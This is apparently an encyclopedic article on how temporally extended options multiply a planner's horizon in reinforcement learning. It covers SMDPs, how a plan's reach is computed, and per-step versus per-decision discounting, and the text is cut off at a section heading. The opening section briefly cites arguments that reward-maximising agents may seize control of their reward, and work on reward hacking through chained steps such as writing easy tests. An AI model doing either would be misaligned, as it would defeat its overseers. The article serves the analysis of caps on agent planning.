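# Horizon multiplication when planning over temporally extended options

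## Options, decisions and primitive steps

Horizon multiplication is the increase in how far ahead a planner can plan when each decision starts a behaviour lasting many time steps instead of a single action. For example, a household robot whose planner is limited to ten decisions per plan can plan ten time steps ahead if each decision sets the motors for one step, but five hundred if each decision starts a fifty-step behaviour, such as crossing a room.

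The number of decisions in a plan, here ten, measures how much searching the planner has to do. With four choices at each decision, there are about a million ten-decision plans to compare. If the planner made a separate four-way choice at each of the five hundred ticks, the number of plans would have 302 digits. How far ahead the planner looks depends instead on *primitive steps*, the single ticks in which the robot takes one lowest-level action. An *option* is a behaviour that runs for one or more primitive steps, and a plan's *reach* is the number of primitive steps it covers, here five hundred.

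The gap between the two numbers matters because several proposals for safer AI rely on limiting how far agents plan ahead or act on their own. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that an agent built to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take control of that reward, if it can, from people who might withhold it. They expected testing to miss this tendency in sufficiently capable long-term planners, and proposed barring developers from building such planners. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worried about agents that learn to earn reward through several steps that only work together, such as writing easy tests and then code that passes them. Their training method rewards each step on its own, so the agent gains nothing from using one step to set up a later one.

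All such limits need a unit. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposed capping the number of consecutive actions an agent may take without a human, but conceded that the length of a sequence depends on how one defines an action. A cap of ten actions allows much more if "cross the room" counts as one action than if "turn the left wheel" does.

### Rewards, discounting and horizons

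The standard setting for this kind of planning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each primitive step an agent observes the state *s* of its environment and takes an action *a*. One step later the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state *s′*, with probability

p(s′ | s, a).

The notation carries the main assumption: the probabilities depend on the present state and action, and nothing earlier makes a difference. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

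G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every unit of delay. An agent with γ near zero mostly ignores distant rewards, while one with γ near one gives them almost full weight. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a γ below one also keeps the return finite when the task never ends and the rewards are bounded.

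How far ahead does a given γ make an agent look? Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, offer a helpful reading of the discount as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the whole process ends. The average number of steps before the end is then

1 / (1 − γ),

which is the usual formula for the *effective horizon*. For γ = 0.99 it gives 100 steps. Planners that search a tree of possible futures commonly take their search depth from this formula, according to Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

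The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it can still affect the agent's choices. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, but a reward 100 steps away still has 37 per cent of its original weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the delay that includes all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight, which is log ε / log γ rounded up. With ε at 5 per cent, the same agent has an effective horizon of 299 steps. Both formulas count units of delay, and whether a unit is a primitive step or a whole decision depends on the discounting rule.

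The last piece is the *value function*, the expected return from a given state under a given policy:

V(s) = E[G | start in s and follow the policy].

The value of a state under a policy equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In this literature, planning mostly means using a model of the environment to compute values with this recursion and then choosing whatever leads to the highest value.

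### What an option is

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, and most later work has adopted this definition. The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the option may start. The *policy* π picks the primitive actions while the option runs. The *termination condition* β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option may start wherever a door is present, its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and it stops once the door is open. An option's *duration*, d, is the number of primitive steps it takes. This number is often random because conditions vary, as when a stiff knob takes longer to turn.

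A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after one step. A planner can therefore have both one-step and fifty-step options available, and a ten-decision plan may cover ten steps or hundreds, depending on which options it uses. Options may also start other options, as when "tidy the kitchen" includes "open the door".

In the simplest version, β depends only on the current state, so an option cannot stop because it has run for too long. For example, a robot pushing at a locked door would keep pushing. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allowed options whose policy and termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the option began. These options can include a *time-out*, a rule that stops the option after a set number of steps even if it has not finished. The definition does not require a time-out, and without one d may have no upper limit.

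The idea of combining many moves into one predates its use in reinforcement learning. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, traced it to a 1968 paper by Saul Amarel on the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle, which treated a sequence of basic moves as a single move. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, added it to STRIPS, the planning program for a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. After solving a task, STRIPS replaced the particular boxes and doors in the plan with blanks and stored the result, which it could reuse as one "macro action" in a later plan. By their account, this cut planning time and allowed much longer plans than STRIPS could previously produce, so horizon multiplication was an early reason for using macro actions.

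Korf's macro-operator is a fixed sequence of primitive moves, so its length is known. An option reacts to what happens while it runs, which makes it far more useful in an uncertain world but also means that its length has to be estimated.

### Why a planner can treat an option as one move

A short theorem in the 1999 paper justifies planning over options. For any MDP and any fixed set of options defined on it, the process that chooses only among those options and runs each one until it stops is a *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP). In an SMDP, each choice may take a different and possibly random amount of time.

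The proof shows that an MDP and a set of options together have the four components of an SMDP. The MDP supplies the states, and the options serve as the actions. Each pairing of a state with an option also has an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over where the option stops and how long it takes. These exist because the environment has no memory beyond its current state and the option has none from before it began, so once the starting state and the option are known, nothing earlier can affect the outcome.

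Sutton and colleagues remarked that this follows more or less directly from the definitions, but it has a large practical effect. Planning methods already proven for SMDPs carry over with their convergence guarantees, and the planner can ignore the forty-nine intermediate states that a fifty-step option passes through. Options change which futures a planner can examine with limited computation, but they don't improve the best achievable return, which primitive actions alone can already reach.

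The theorem requires each option to run to its end and the set of options to stay fixed. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that the SMDP view no longer holds if the agent can interrupt options midway. If further training changes the options, the planner faces a different SMDP, in which the same ten decisions may cover a different number of steps.

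To plan with an option, a planner needs a model of what it does, and this has two parts. The first is the expected reward collected along the way, discounted back to the moment the option starts:

R(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ],

where *o* is the option and *k* the random number of steps it takes. The second part describes where and when the option stops:

P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps).

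The value of choosing option o in state s is R(s, o) plus the sum, over every possible stopping state s′, of P(s′ | s, o) times V(s′). The calculation has the same form for a primitive action, so the same algorithms work on both.

The second formula combines the probability of an outcome and its delay into one number, so the model no longer gives the option's duration separately. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an option always stops in the same state after exactly 50 steps. The model's entry for that state is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. An option with an even chance of stopping there after 10 steps or after 118 has the same entry, though its average duration is 64 steps and its longest is more than twice the first option's. If the rewards also match, the planner treats the two options as equivalent. Anyone auditing the planner's reach therefore needs records of how long options actually ran.

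### Decisions, iterations and steps

"How far" a planner looks can mean any of three numbers: the number of decisions in a plan, the number of primitive steps the plan covers, or the number of *iterations*, the passes a planning algorithm makes over its estimates before it returns a plan. The number of iterations most often causes confusion.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the difference with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with the goal in one of the hallways. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions, but a third of its moves go in an unintended direction. It also has eight hallway options, two per room, each of which takes it from anywhere in the room to one of the exits. They planned with value iteration, which starts from a guess at every cell's value and repeatedly recomputes each value from those of the cells that could come next. With single moves only, correct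 values spread outward from the goal by one cell per iteration, so most cells still held their initial zero after two iterations. When the hallway options were added, two iterations were enough to value every cell accurately.

With the goal in the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well as hallway options, which never stop there. For the first two iterations, values again spread cell by cell. They then reached a hallway, and from the third iteration they spread room by room. The resulting plans mix long options with single moves, so multiplying the number of decisions by one typical duration would misjudge the length of many of them.

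In both experiments, each iteration lengthened the plans under consideration by one decision, but this isn't true of every algorithm. Silver and Ciosek's algorithm joins option models into longer ones while it plans. It can join a model to itself, so a single iteration can double the stretch that a model covers. Silver and Ciosek tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

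| Discs | Moves in the shortest solution | Iterations using single moves only | Iterations when options are built first, then fixed | Iterations when options are combined during planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 255 | 256 | 74 | 9 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 4,096 | 1,142 | 13 |

Each iteration in the last column takes more computation than one of ordinary value iteration, so the planner saves less computation than the raw counts suggest. Even so, if a rule stopped this planner after thirteen iterations, it would have a complete plan of 4,095 moves. If the finished model were then added to the planner's options, the same behaviour would count as 1 decision, 13 iterations or 4,095 primitive steps.

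The field's terminology is confusing here because "horizon" can count either decisions or primitive steps. Klissarov and colleagues write that an agent with options plans over "a much shorter effective horizon", because hundreds of primitive steps may shrink to a handful of decisions. They are counting decisions for a task of fixed length. If a cap fixes the number of decisions instead, the same options make the horizon much longer in primitive steps.

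## Adding up option durations to find a plan's reach

A plan's reach is the sum of the durations of its options. If N decisions start options that last d₁, d₂ and so on up to d_N primitive steps, then

reach = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N.

When every option lasts the same number of steps, d, a plan of N options reaches N × d steps. The household robot's ten options of fifty steps each therefore reach five hundred steps. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) uses the same sum to convert between the number of decisions and the number of primitive steps. Finding the right durations is harder than adding them, because options may vary in length, stop at random or contain other options.

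### Options of known length

*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of decisions directly. Its agent, a model that takes in images and text, solves puzzles and text-based household and science tasks. At each decision, the agent produces a sequence of actions and chooses whether to carry out 1, 2, 4 or 8 of them before looking at the result. Each decision uses one unit of a fixed budget, however many actions it starts, and the episode ends when the budget runs out. A budget of K decisions therefore allows up to 8K primitive steps.

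In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the budget was six decisions, or at most 48 steps. The trained agent averaged 30.1 steps per episode because it sometimes chose shorter runs and an episode ends early when it solves the puzzle. For the longest science tasks, a budget of 18 decisions allowed 144 steps. These budgets cover a whole episode, including new observations along the way, whereas a decision cap covers a single plan, but the maximum number of steps is calculated the same way for both.

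If the lengths differ, one has to add them item by item. Cheng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a planner on PushT, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. For goals 75 steps away, one of their schedules used four options of 25, 20, 15 and 15 steps. Multiplying four decisions by the longest option would give 100 steps, and by the shortest, 60. The planner keeps its own running total by subtracting the durations already used from the distance to the goal:

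steps remaining before option r = H − (d₁ + … + d_{r−1}),

where H is the initial distance, here 75. Before the four options, the remaining distance is 75, 50, 30 and 15 steps.

Reversing the order of the durations leaves the sum at 75, but it lowered the success rate from 84 to 70 per cent in a test of 50 starting positions. Plans with equal reach can therefore perform quite differently. The planner may also run for longer than the schedule's total. If the block is not in place after 75 steps, the planner keeps starting options of the last length on the list until it has used 150 steps. The schedule that ends with 15-step options can grow from four decisions to nine, and the reversed one, which ends with a 25-step option, can grow to seven. An auditor should therefore take N from the rule that stops the planner.

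SAGE simulates only the current option at each stage, so its 75 steps are the length of the whole schedule, not of any single simulation. Other planners look far ahead but carry out only the beginning of each plan. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm with a coarse planner above a fine one. One prediction by the coarse planner can cover two seconds, for which the fine planner needs up to 16 predictions. Both planners replan at every step, so a log of executed behaviour would contain only the first part of each long plan. The reach of a system like this is therefore the sum of the planned durations, not the executed ones.

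### Options that stop at random

Many options have no set length. In the simplest case, an option stops with the same probability p after every step. The chance that it lasts exactly k steps is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, its mean duration is 1/p, and its variance is (1 − p)/p². For p = 0.02, the mean is 50 steps and the variance is 2,450, so the standard deviation is about 49.5 steps, almost as large as the mean.

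The mean reach of a plan is the sum of the mean durations, even if the durations affect one another. For the spread, one adds the variances and takes the square root, which is correct only if the durations are independent. Five independent options with p = 0.02 give

mean reach = 5 × 50 = 250 steps,

standard deviation = √(5 × 2,450) ≈ 111 steps.

The plan lasts longer than x steps exactly when fewer than five stops occur in the first x steps, so the binomial distribution gives the probability that it does. About one plan in twenty lasts more than 455 steps, and about one in a hundred lasts more than 576.

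Options with the same mean can have very different extremes, as these three five-decision plans show:

| How each option stops | Mean reach | Standard deviation | Reach that one plan in twenty exceeds | Maximum reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always after 50 steps | 250 | 0 | Not applicable | 250 |
| After 1 to 99 steps, all equally likely | 250 | 64 | About 355 | 495 |
| With probability 0.02 after each step | 250 | 111 | About 455 | None |

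The middle row follows a design that Fruit and Lazaric tested in a square grid. Their options move the agent in a straight line for up to m cells, and the chance of stopping rises with each step until it reaches 1 at step m. Every length from 1 to m is then equally likely, so the mean length is (m + 1)/2. In their simulations, the number of steps per decision settled close to that value when m was much smaller than the grid. When m was close to the width of the grid, the number was slightly lower because walls cut some options short. A mean calculated from an option's design should therefore be checked in the environment where the option will run.

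Independence also needs checking, because a slippery floor might slow down every option in a plan at once. If the five durations with p = 0.02 were random but always equal to one another, the mean reach would still be 250 steps, but the standard deviation would rise from 111 to about 247. When durations are independent, long and short ones partly cancel out, so the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean as plans get longer. Fifty of these independent options have a mean reach of 2,500 steps and a standard deviation of 350, or 14 per cent of the mean, compared with 44 per cent for five.

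### When there is no maximum

The worst case is the sum of the options' longest possible durations, if these exist. Fruit and Lazaric proved that, in an environment with finitely many states, an option whose behaviour depends only on the current state has a maximum duration if it can never visit the same state twice before it stops. If it can return to a state, it may repeat the same loop any number of times, so its duration has no maximum.

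An option's duration either has a hard maximum or has a tail that shrinks roughly exponentially, so it can't have the thin tails of a bell curve without a hard maximum. For example, an option with p = 0.02 outlasts k steps with probability 0.98ᵏ, which falls tenfold about every 114 steps. It runs longer than about 684 steps only once in a million runs, but it has no maximum duration.

The hallway options in Sutton, Precup and Singh's four-room grid have no maximum duration, although each follows a path of only a few cells. A move can go in an unintended direction, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent can therefore occupy the same cell twice, so by the rule above the option can last for any number of steps. A time-out would restore a maximum, because the option would count its steps and the same combination of cell and step count could never recur.

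This analysis assumes that every option eventually stops, but the definition of an option doesn't guarantee this. Silver and Ciosek treat a policy followed forever as an option whose stopping probability is zero. A planner with such an option can commit to an unlimited number of steps in one decision.

### Working back from steps to decisions

Some research starts with a task of known length and asks how many decisions it takes. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, studied tasks that last exactly H primitive steps. If every option lasts d steps, the number of decisions is

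N = H / d,

so a 500-step task with 50-step options takes ten decisions. (Their own notation uses d for the number of decisions.) For random durations they took a bound from renewal theory, the mathematics of counting events that random gaps separate. With high probability, the number of decisions stays below H divided by the shortest mean duration of any option, plus a margin. The margin grows with the square root of H and with the difference between the longest and shortest possible durations.

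Drappo and colleagues wanted to know when options make a task easier to learn. They measured this by *regret*, the total reward an agent misses during learning compared with the best policy. For options of fixed duration d, their upper bound on regret grows in proportion to

(H / d) · √(SOK) · (d + √S · H),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, O the number of options and K the number of episodes. Longer options reduce the first factor, which is the number of decisions. The last factor still contains H, because the task lasts as long as before.

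They say this effect reduces the planning horizon, by which they mean the number of decisions. Under a decision cap, N is fixed instead, so longer options increase H.

### Planning passes in the four-room grid

A cap on decisions and a cap on iterations coincide when options have deterministic outcomes, but not when outcomes are random. According to *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022), in the deterministic case value iteration needs exactly as many iterations to find a policy as that policy needs options to reach the end of the task. Each iteration then adds one decision, and the plan's reach is the sum of the durations of the options along the way.

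In the four-room experiment with the goal inside a room, reach grew unevenly from one iteration to the next. Correct values spread only one cell at a time at first, but by the fourth iteration the planner had nearly correct values everywhere. Sutton and colleagues point out that with single moves alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had non-zero values by then.

More iterations can also make a plan shorter. In the third iteration, the cell in the lower right corner got its value from a roundabout plan that went up to a hallway and then down to the goal. The fourth iteration replaced this plan with a more direct one. Adding longer options doesn't always reduce the number of iterations. Sutton and colleagues cite earlier work in which it slowed value iteration because the initial value estimates were too high.

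Designers may also choose options to reduce the number of planning iterations. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) counts the iterations until every estimated value stays within a chosen error of the correct one, and looks for the set of options that minimizes this count. With a better set, the planner finishes in fewer iterations, although the goal is still the same number of primitive steps away.

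### Options that start other options

With nested options, durations multiply from level to level. Suppose a planner has L levels, counting the top one, and each level makes k calls to the level below, with the lowest level calling single actions. The reach is then

kᴸ primitive steps.

For k = 10, one level reaches 10 steps, two reach 100 and three reach 1,000. If the levels make different numbers of calls, the reach is the product of those numbers. The household robot might make ten top-level decisions such as "tidy the kitchen". If each decision starts ten options such as "open the door", and each option lasts fifty steps, the plan covers 5,000 steps with only ten top-level decisions.

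The top level may hold no record of this growth. As Klissarov and colleagues note, the levels below determine how long each decision lasts, so a level can plan without modelling those durations explicitly. This is convenient for the designer, but to find the plan's reach, an auditor has to examine the lower levels or time the options from outside.

Nesting also affects the spread. For example, a parent option might call shorter options one after another. Each shorter option stops with probability 0.2 after every step, and whenever one stops, the parent has a 0.1 chance of stopping too. The parent therefore has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 chance of stopping on any given step. Its duration has the same distribution as that of the single-level option with p = 0.02, so an observer could not detect the extra level by timing the parent.

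Making the shorter options more predictable makes the parent's duration only slightly more predictable. If each shorter option lasted exactly five steps, the parent's mean duration would still be 50 steps, and its standard deviation would fall only from 49.5 to 47.4. Almost all the spread comes from the number of calls the parent makes, which would still have no upper limit.

### Options built while planning

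So far the options have stayed the same while the planner worked. Silver and Ciosek's algorithm instead builds new options from old ones as it plans. To join two options, it combines their models as if the second option started wherever the first one stopped. Writing R for the discounted reward and P for the discounted chances of stopping in each state, the joined model is

R = R₁ + P₁R₂ and P = P₁P₂.

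A combination of two option models has the same form as any other option model, so the algorithm can immediately combine it with another. At each iteration, the algorithm searches for the best combination of two models for each of several subgoals, such as placing a given disc on a given peg in the Tower of Hanoi.

If the algorithm starts with single moves, its models cover one move after the first iteration, and each later iteration can at most double that. After 13 iterations, they can cover up to 4,096 moves. The algorithm found the 4,095-move solution for 12 discs in 13 iterations, which is just within this limit.

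Silver and Ciosek repeated the test with random errors. In this version of the Tower of Hanoi, each attempted move has a 40 per cent chance of turning into a different legal move. They also used grids of nested rooms, in which each level is a three-by-three arrangement of copies of the level below, so a four-level grid is 81 cells wide. In the random version of the grids, the agent fails to move 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the number of iterations, followed in brackets by the average number of updates to each state.

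| Problem | Single moves only | Options built first, then fixed | Options combined during planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 4 discs, random errors | 50 (832) | 48 (2,640) | 22 (1,293) |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 discs, random errors | 763 (10,059) | 335 (19,200) | 54 (6,858) |
| Four-level rooms, no errors | 214 (214) | 65 (595) | 24 (44) |
| Four-level rooms, random errors | 239 (239) | 95 (980) | 33 (90) |

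Combining options still took the fewest iterations, but random errors reduced its advantage. Each extra disc added about eight iterations in the puzzle with random errors, compared with one in the ordinary puzzle. Combining options saved less computation than the iteration counts suggest. With eight discs and random errors, it took one-fourteenth as many iterations as single moves but only about a third fewer updates per state, and each update takes more computation. With four discs, it needed more updates than single moves did.

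These results show that a cap on iterations does not usefully fix a plan's reach in advance, because reach also depends on the algorithm and on how predictable the environment is. With a cap of 13 iterations, planning with single moves could solve three discs (7 moves) in the ordinary Tower of Hanoi. Options built first and then fixed could solve five discs (31 moves), and options combined during planning could solve twelve (4,095 moves). With random errors, all three methods would manage only two discs.

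The algorithm can at most double the reach of its models at each iteration. This limits a plan's reach in principle, but the limit is so high that it would rarely constrain a plan. If the algorithm starts with single moves, the limit is 4,096 moves for 13 iterations, 524,288 for 20 and more than 500 million for 30. If it starts with fifty-step options, each figure is fifty times larger.

In the Tower of Hanoi test, every move has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so an option's expected reward is minus its mean number of moves. Any planner could track length in a similar way by keeping an undiscounted count of primitive steps alongside its real rewards. Joining two options would update the count automatically. The count would give the mean reach, but not the spread or the maximum.

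### Common mistakes

The most tempting error is to use the mean duration where the question calls for the maximum. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *OptionZero*, provide an unusually clear measurement of the difference. Their program extends MuZero, a game-playing system that searches a tree of possible futures with a learned model. A neural network proposes at most one option in each state, a sequence of actions up to a set maximum length, and the search can follow either that option or a single action. Each search consists of 50 simulated runs through the tree. Since each run can extend the deepest branch by one option at most, the greatest possible depth is 50 times the maximum option length. Huang and colleagues trained three versions on 26 Atari games:

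| Maximum option length | Average search depth | Greatest search depth, averaged over games | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 14.5 | 48.5 | 50 |
| 3 actions | 20.7 | 121.5 | 150 |
| 6 actions | 24.9 | Over 190 | 300 |

Going from single actions to six-action options increased the average depth by about 70 per cent and the greatest depth roughly fourfold. In the game *Hero*, the average fell from 22 actions to 12 while the greatest depth rose from 50 to 276, so the average alone can be a misleading measure of how far ahead the program looks.

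Durations recorded during play would also have given a misleading estimate of the plan's reach. The version with six-action options still used single actions for most of its moves, so its average decision lasted only 2.03 actions. Multiplying that by 50 gives about 100 actions, little more than a third of the depth the search reached in *Hero*. Averages are suitable for estimating typical computation or behaviour, but a safety limit requires the maximum duration or, if there is no maximum, a duration and the probability of exceeding it.

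The other common mistake is to count only the top level, which is easy to do even when the lower level looks primitive. In these Atari experiments, the program repeats each action for four frames, as is standard in the field, so a six-action option lasts 24 frames. If one frame is the primitive step, the deepest search in *Hero* covered 276 × 4 = 1,104 steps with a budget of 50 simulations.

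## Applying the discount per step or per decision

Rewards hundreds of steps into a plan may have almost no weight. How fast their weight falls depends on the discount factor γ and on how often the planner applies it. With γ = 0.99 and options that each last twenty steps, a planner that applies γ at every primitive step has an effective horizon of about 100 steps. If it applies γ only once per option, the horizon is about 2,000 steps.

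### Discounting every step

Per-step discounting is the standard rule for options. When an option lasts d steps, the return from its start splits into the rewards collected along the way and everything that follows:

G = (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d) + γᵈG′,

where G′ is the return from the moment the option stops. One decision therefore multiplies the value of everything after it by γᵈ. The option models of Sutton and colleagues already include this factor, and so does their learning rule, which counts the steps each option took and raises γ to that power.

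For γ = 0.99 and d = 20, the factor is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. Putting it into the usual formula for the effective horizon gives

1 / (1 − 0.818) ≈ 5.5 decisions,

or about 110 primitive steps. A planner that chooses single actions has a horizon of 100 steps, so the options have added almost nothing. Even the extra ten steps are an effect of counting in whole options, because the formula gives all twenty steps of an option the weight of its first step. In the return itself, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight whether the agent gets there by a hundred actions or by five options. The stricter 95 per cent horizon barely changes either: it is 299 steps for single actions and 15 options, or 300 steps, for twenty-step options.

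Standard semi-Markov discounting therefore does not lengthen foresight. Options reduce the computation needed to search as far as the discount allows, but they do not extend that distance. Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) objected to this in *Per-Decision Option Discounting*. Standard discounting multiplies the value of a hundred-step option's outcome by γ¹⁰⁰, so the outcome may have little influence on the plan, however sophisticated the option is.

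An agent with a short horizon can still pursue a distant reward if no nearer reward competes with it. Sutton and colleagues used γ = 0.9 in their grid of four rooms, an effective horizon of ten steps. At that discount, a reward twenty steps away keeps 12 per cent of its weight, which was enough to guide the agent to the goal because the grid contained no other reward.

### Discounting every decision

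Under per-decision discounting, the planner multiplies the value of the stopping state by γ once, however long the option took. The horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) decisions, which at γ = 0.99 is 100 decisions, or about 2,000 primitive steps with twenty-step options. A planner using single actions would need a discount factor of 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.9995, for the same horizon.

The table compares the two rules for γ = 0.99:

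| Steps per option | Per-step discounting: factor for one option | Per-step discounting: horizon | Per-decision discounting: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 100 decisions, 100 steps | 100 decisions, 100 steps |
| 10 | 0.904 | 10.5 decisions, 105 steps | 100 decisions, 1,000 steps |
| 20 | 0.818 | 5.5 decisions, 110 steps | 100 decisions, 2,000 steps |
| 50 | 0.605 | 2.5 decisions, 127 steps | 100 decisions, 5,000 steps |
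| 100 | 0.366 | 1.6 decisions, 158 steps | 100 decisions, 10,000 steps |

The slow rise in the third column comes entirely from counting in whole options. The rise in the last column is real, because rewards thousands of steps away still have substantial weight.

The choice of rule can also change which route a planner chooses. Suppose it can reach the same reward through one option of 100 steps or two options of ten steps each. Per-step discounting gives the reward a weight of 0.37 by the long route and 0.82 by the short one, so the planner takes the short route. Per-decision discounting gives weights of 0.99 and 0.98, so the planner takes the long route, which has one fewer decision but five times as many steps.

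### Options of random length

When an option's duration D is random, per-step discounting uses the average of γᴰ over all the possible durations. This is never smaller than γ raised to the average duration, because short runs raise the average factor by more than equally long overruns lower it. For an option that stops with probability p after every step, the average is

E[γᴰ] = pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ).

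With p = 0.05, the mean duration is 20 steps and the average factor at γ = 0.99 is 0.832, compared with 0.818 for an option that always lasts 20 steps. With p = 0.02, the mean is 50 steps and the difference is larger, at 0.664 compared with 0.605. The randomness therefore gives a variable option a slightly higher value than a fixed one with the same mean, if both collect the same rewards and valuable rewards come after they end. It doesn't extend the horizon, because rewards still lose 1 per cent of their weight at every primitive step.

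*The Expected-Length Model of Options* (Abel, Winder and colleagues, 2019) proposed ignoring this gap so that a planner has fewer numbers to estimate. Its model stores the option's mean duration μ and the probability of stopping in each state, and uses γ^μ in place of the average of γᴰ. To learn the standard model from experience, a planner may have to estimate how likely the option is to stop in each state after one step, after two steps and so on. Even if it ignores everything beyond 1/(1 − γ) steps, this takes about 100 numbers for every pair of starting and stopping states at γ = 0.99, compared with about two for the expected-length model.

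The expected-length model works best when durations vary little. In an example constructed to show the difference, an option finishes in two steps about half the time and otherwise takes a slow route on which the agent often gets stuck. The model treats the option as always taking about five steps, which it seldom does. Abel and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error for tasks where the agent must reach a goal, assuming that every option has some minimum chance of stopping in any state. The bound is tightest for options that run for a long time and have nearly fixed durations.

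They then compared the two models on four simulated tasks, including the four rooms and a taxi that picks up passengers. Each action had a one-in-five chance of going wrong, and γ was 0.99. Both models eventually led to equally good behaviour, and the expected-length model often needed less experience. It was less reliable in a small grid where a short bridge crosses a room full of pits. An agent that happened to cross safely a few times overestimated the bridge's value until it had fallen into the pits often enough.

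The expected-length model also makes it easier to check a planner's mean reach because, unlike the standard model, it keeps each option's mean duration as a separate number.

### Time dilation

Harutyunyan and colleagues treated per-decision discounting as a way to give options real foresight. They began with an agent that has to choose between two goals. The nearer goal is k steps away and pays z, the farther one is K steps away and pays a larger reward Z, and there are no other rewards. Under per-step discounting, the agent chooses the larger reward only if

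γᴷZ > γᵏz, or equivalently γᴷ⁻ᵏ > z/Z.

If the larger reward is worth twice as much as the smaller one, an agent with γ = 0.99 will travel up to 68 extra steps for it, and one with γ = 0.95 will travel up to 13. Adding the same delay to both routes does not affect which one the agent chooses, but doubling the size of the map can, because it doubles the extra distance.

Giving the agent one option for each goal doesn't help under per-step discounting, because the options still take K and k steps. Harutyunyan and colleagues considered this unsatisfactory, since the length of a primitive step is fairly arbitrary. If the agent instead discounts once per option, it applies the same factor to both rewards and always chooses the larger one, whatever the distance.

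Their general scheme uses three discount factors where the standard model has one. Rewards collected during an option lose weight by γ_r per step. The value of the stopping state loses weight by γ_p for each step the option took, and by γ_d once for the decision. The part of the option's model that describes where it stops becomes

P(s′ | s, o) = γ_d · Σₖ γ_pᵏ · Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps).

Setting γ_p equal to γ_r and γ_d to 1 recovers the standard rule. Setting γ_p to 1 and γ_d below 1 gives per-decision discounting between options. Harutyunyan and colleagues call the resulting extension of the horizon *time dilation*.

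As a result, a reward's weight no longer falls steadily with delay. With fifty-step options, γ_r and γ_d at 0.99, and γ_p at 1, a reward on the last step of the first option has a weight of 0.61, while a reward one step later, at the start of the next option, has a weight of 0.99. The agent would therefore value the same reward about 60 per cent more just after the boundary between options than just before it.

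#### An equivalent discount for each step

Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that, after suitable changes to the rewards and stopping probabilities, planning with γ_p and γ_d is equivalent to planning with a single discount per primitive step:

κ = γ_p(1 − β(1 − γ_d)),

where β is the probability that the option stops in the state it has just reached. If the option continues, only γ_p applies. If it stops, γ_d applies as well, and κ averages the two cases.

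This formula covers both discounting rules. If γ_d is 1, then κ equals γ_p for every value of β, so the length of the options has no effect on the horizon. If γ_p is 1 and β is constant, then

1 / (1 − κ) = (1/β) × 1/(1 − γ_d),

which is the mean duration of an option multiplied by the horizon in decisions. For β = 0.05 and γ_d = 0.99, κ is 0.9995 and the horizon is 20 × 100 = 2,000 steps. The theorem assumes that every option has a maximum duration, so an option like this would need a time-out, but a sufficiently late one would barely change the result.

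#### Bias and variance

A longer horizon usually makes values harder to estimate from limited data, because errors build up over more steps. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that raising γ_p can instead make them easier to estimate. When an option's duration is random, γ_p to the power of that duration is random too, which adds noise to any estimate of the option's model. Setting γ_p = 1 removes this noise because the factor is then always 1.

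Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the estimation error is

((a − b)·w + a·v) / ((1 − γ_d·a)·√n),

where n is the number of sampled runs of each option, *a* is γ_p raised to the shortest duration of any option, and *b* is γ_p raised to the longest. The quantity w measures how valuable the stopping states are, and v measures how much their value varies for a single option. As γ_p approaches 1, a − b shrinks to zero. An option that always stops in the same state has v = 0, so if every option is like this, the whole bound is zero at γ_p = 1. If options can stop in states of very different value, the term with v remains and a lower γ_p may be better.

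Time dilation can't lengthen the horizon without biasing the values, meaning that they differ from those per-step discounting would give. The bias grows with the gap between γ_p and γ_r and with the size of the discount per decision, although the two can partly cancel out. A particular choice of γ_d removes the bias, but only by restoring the standard discount. For an option that always takes 20 steps, with γ_r = 0.99 and γ_p = 1, the unbiased γ_d is 0.818, which brings the horizon back to about 110 steps.

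#### Three experiments

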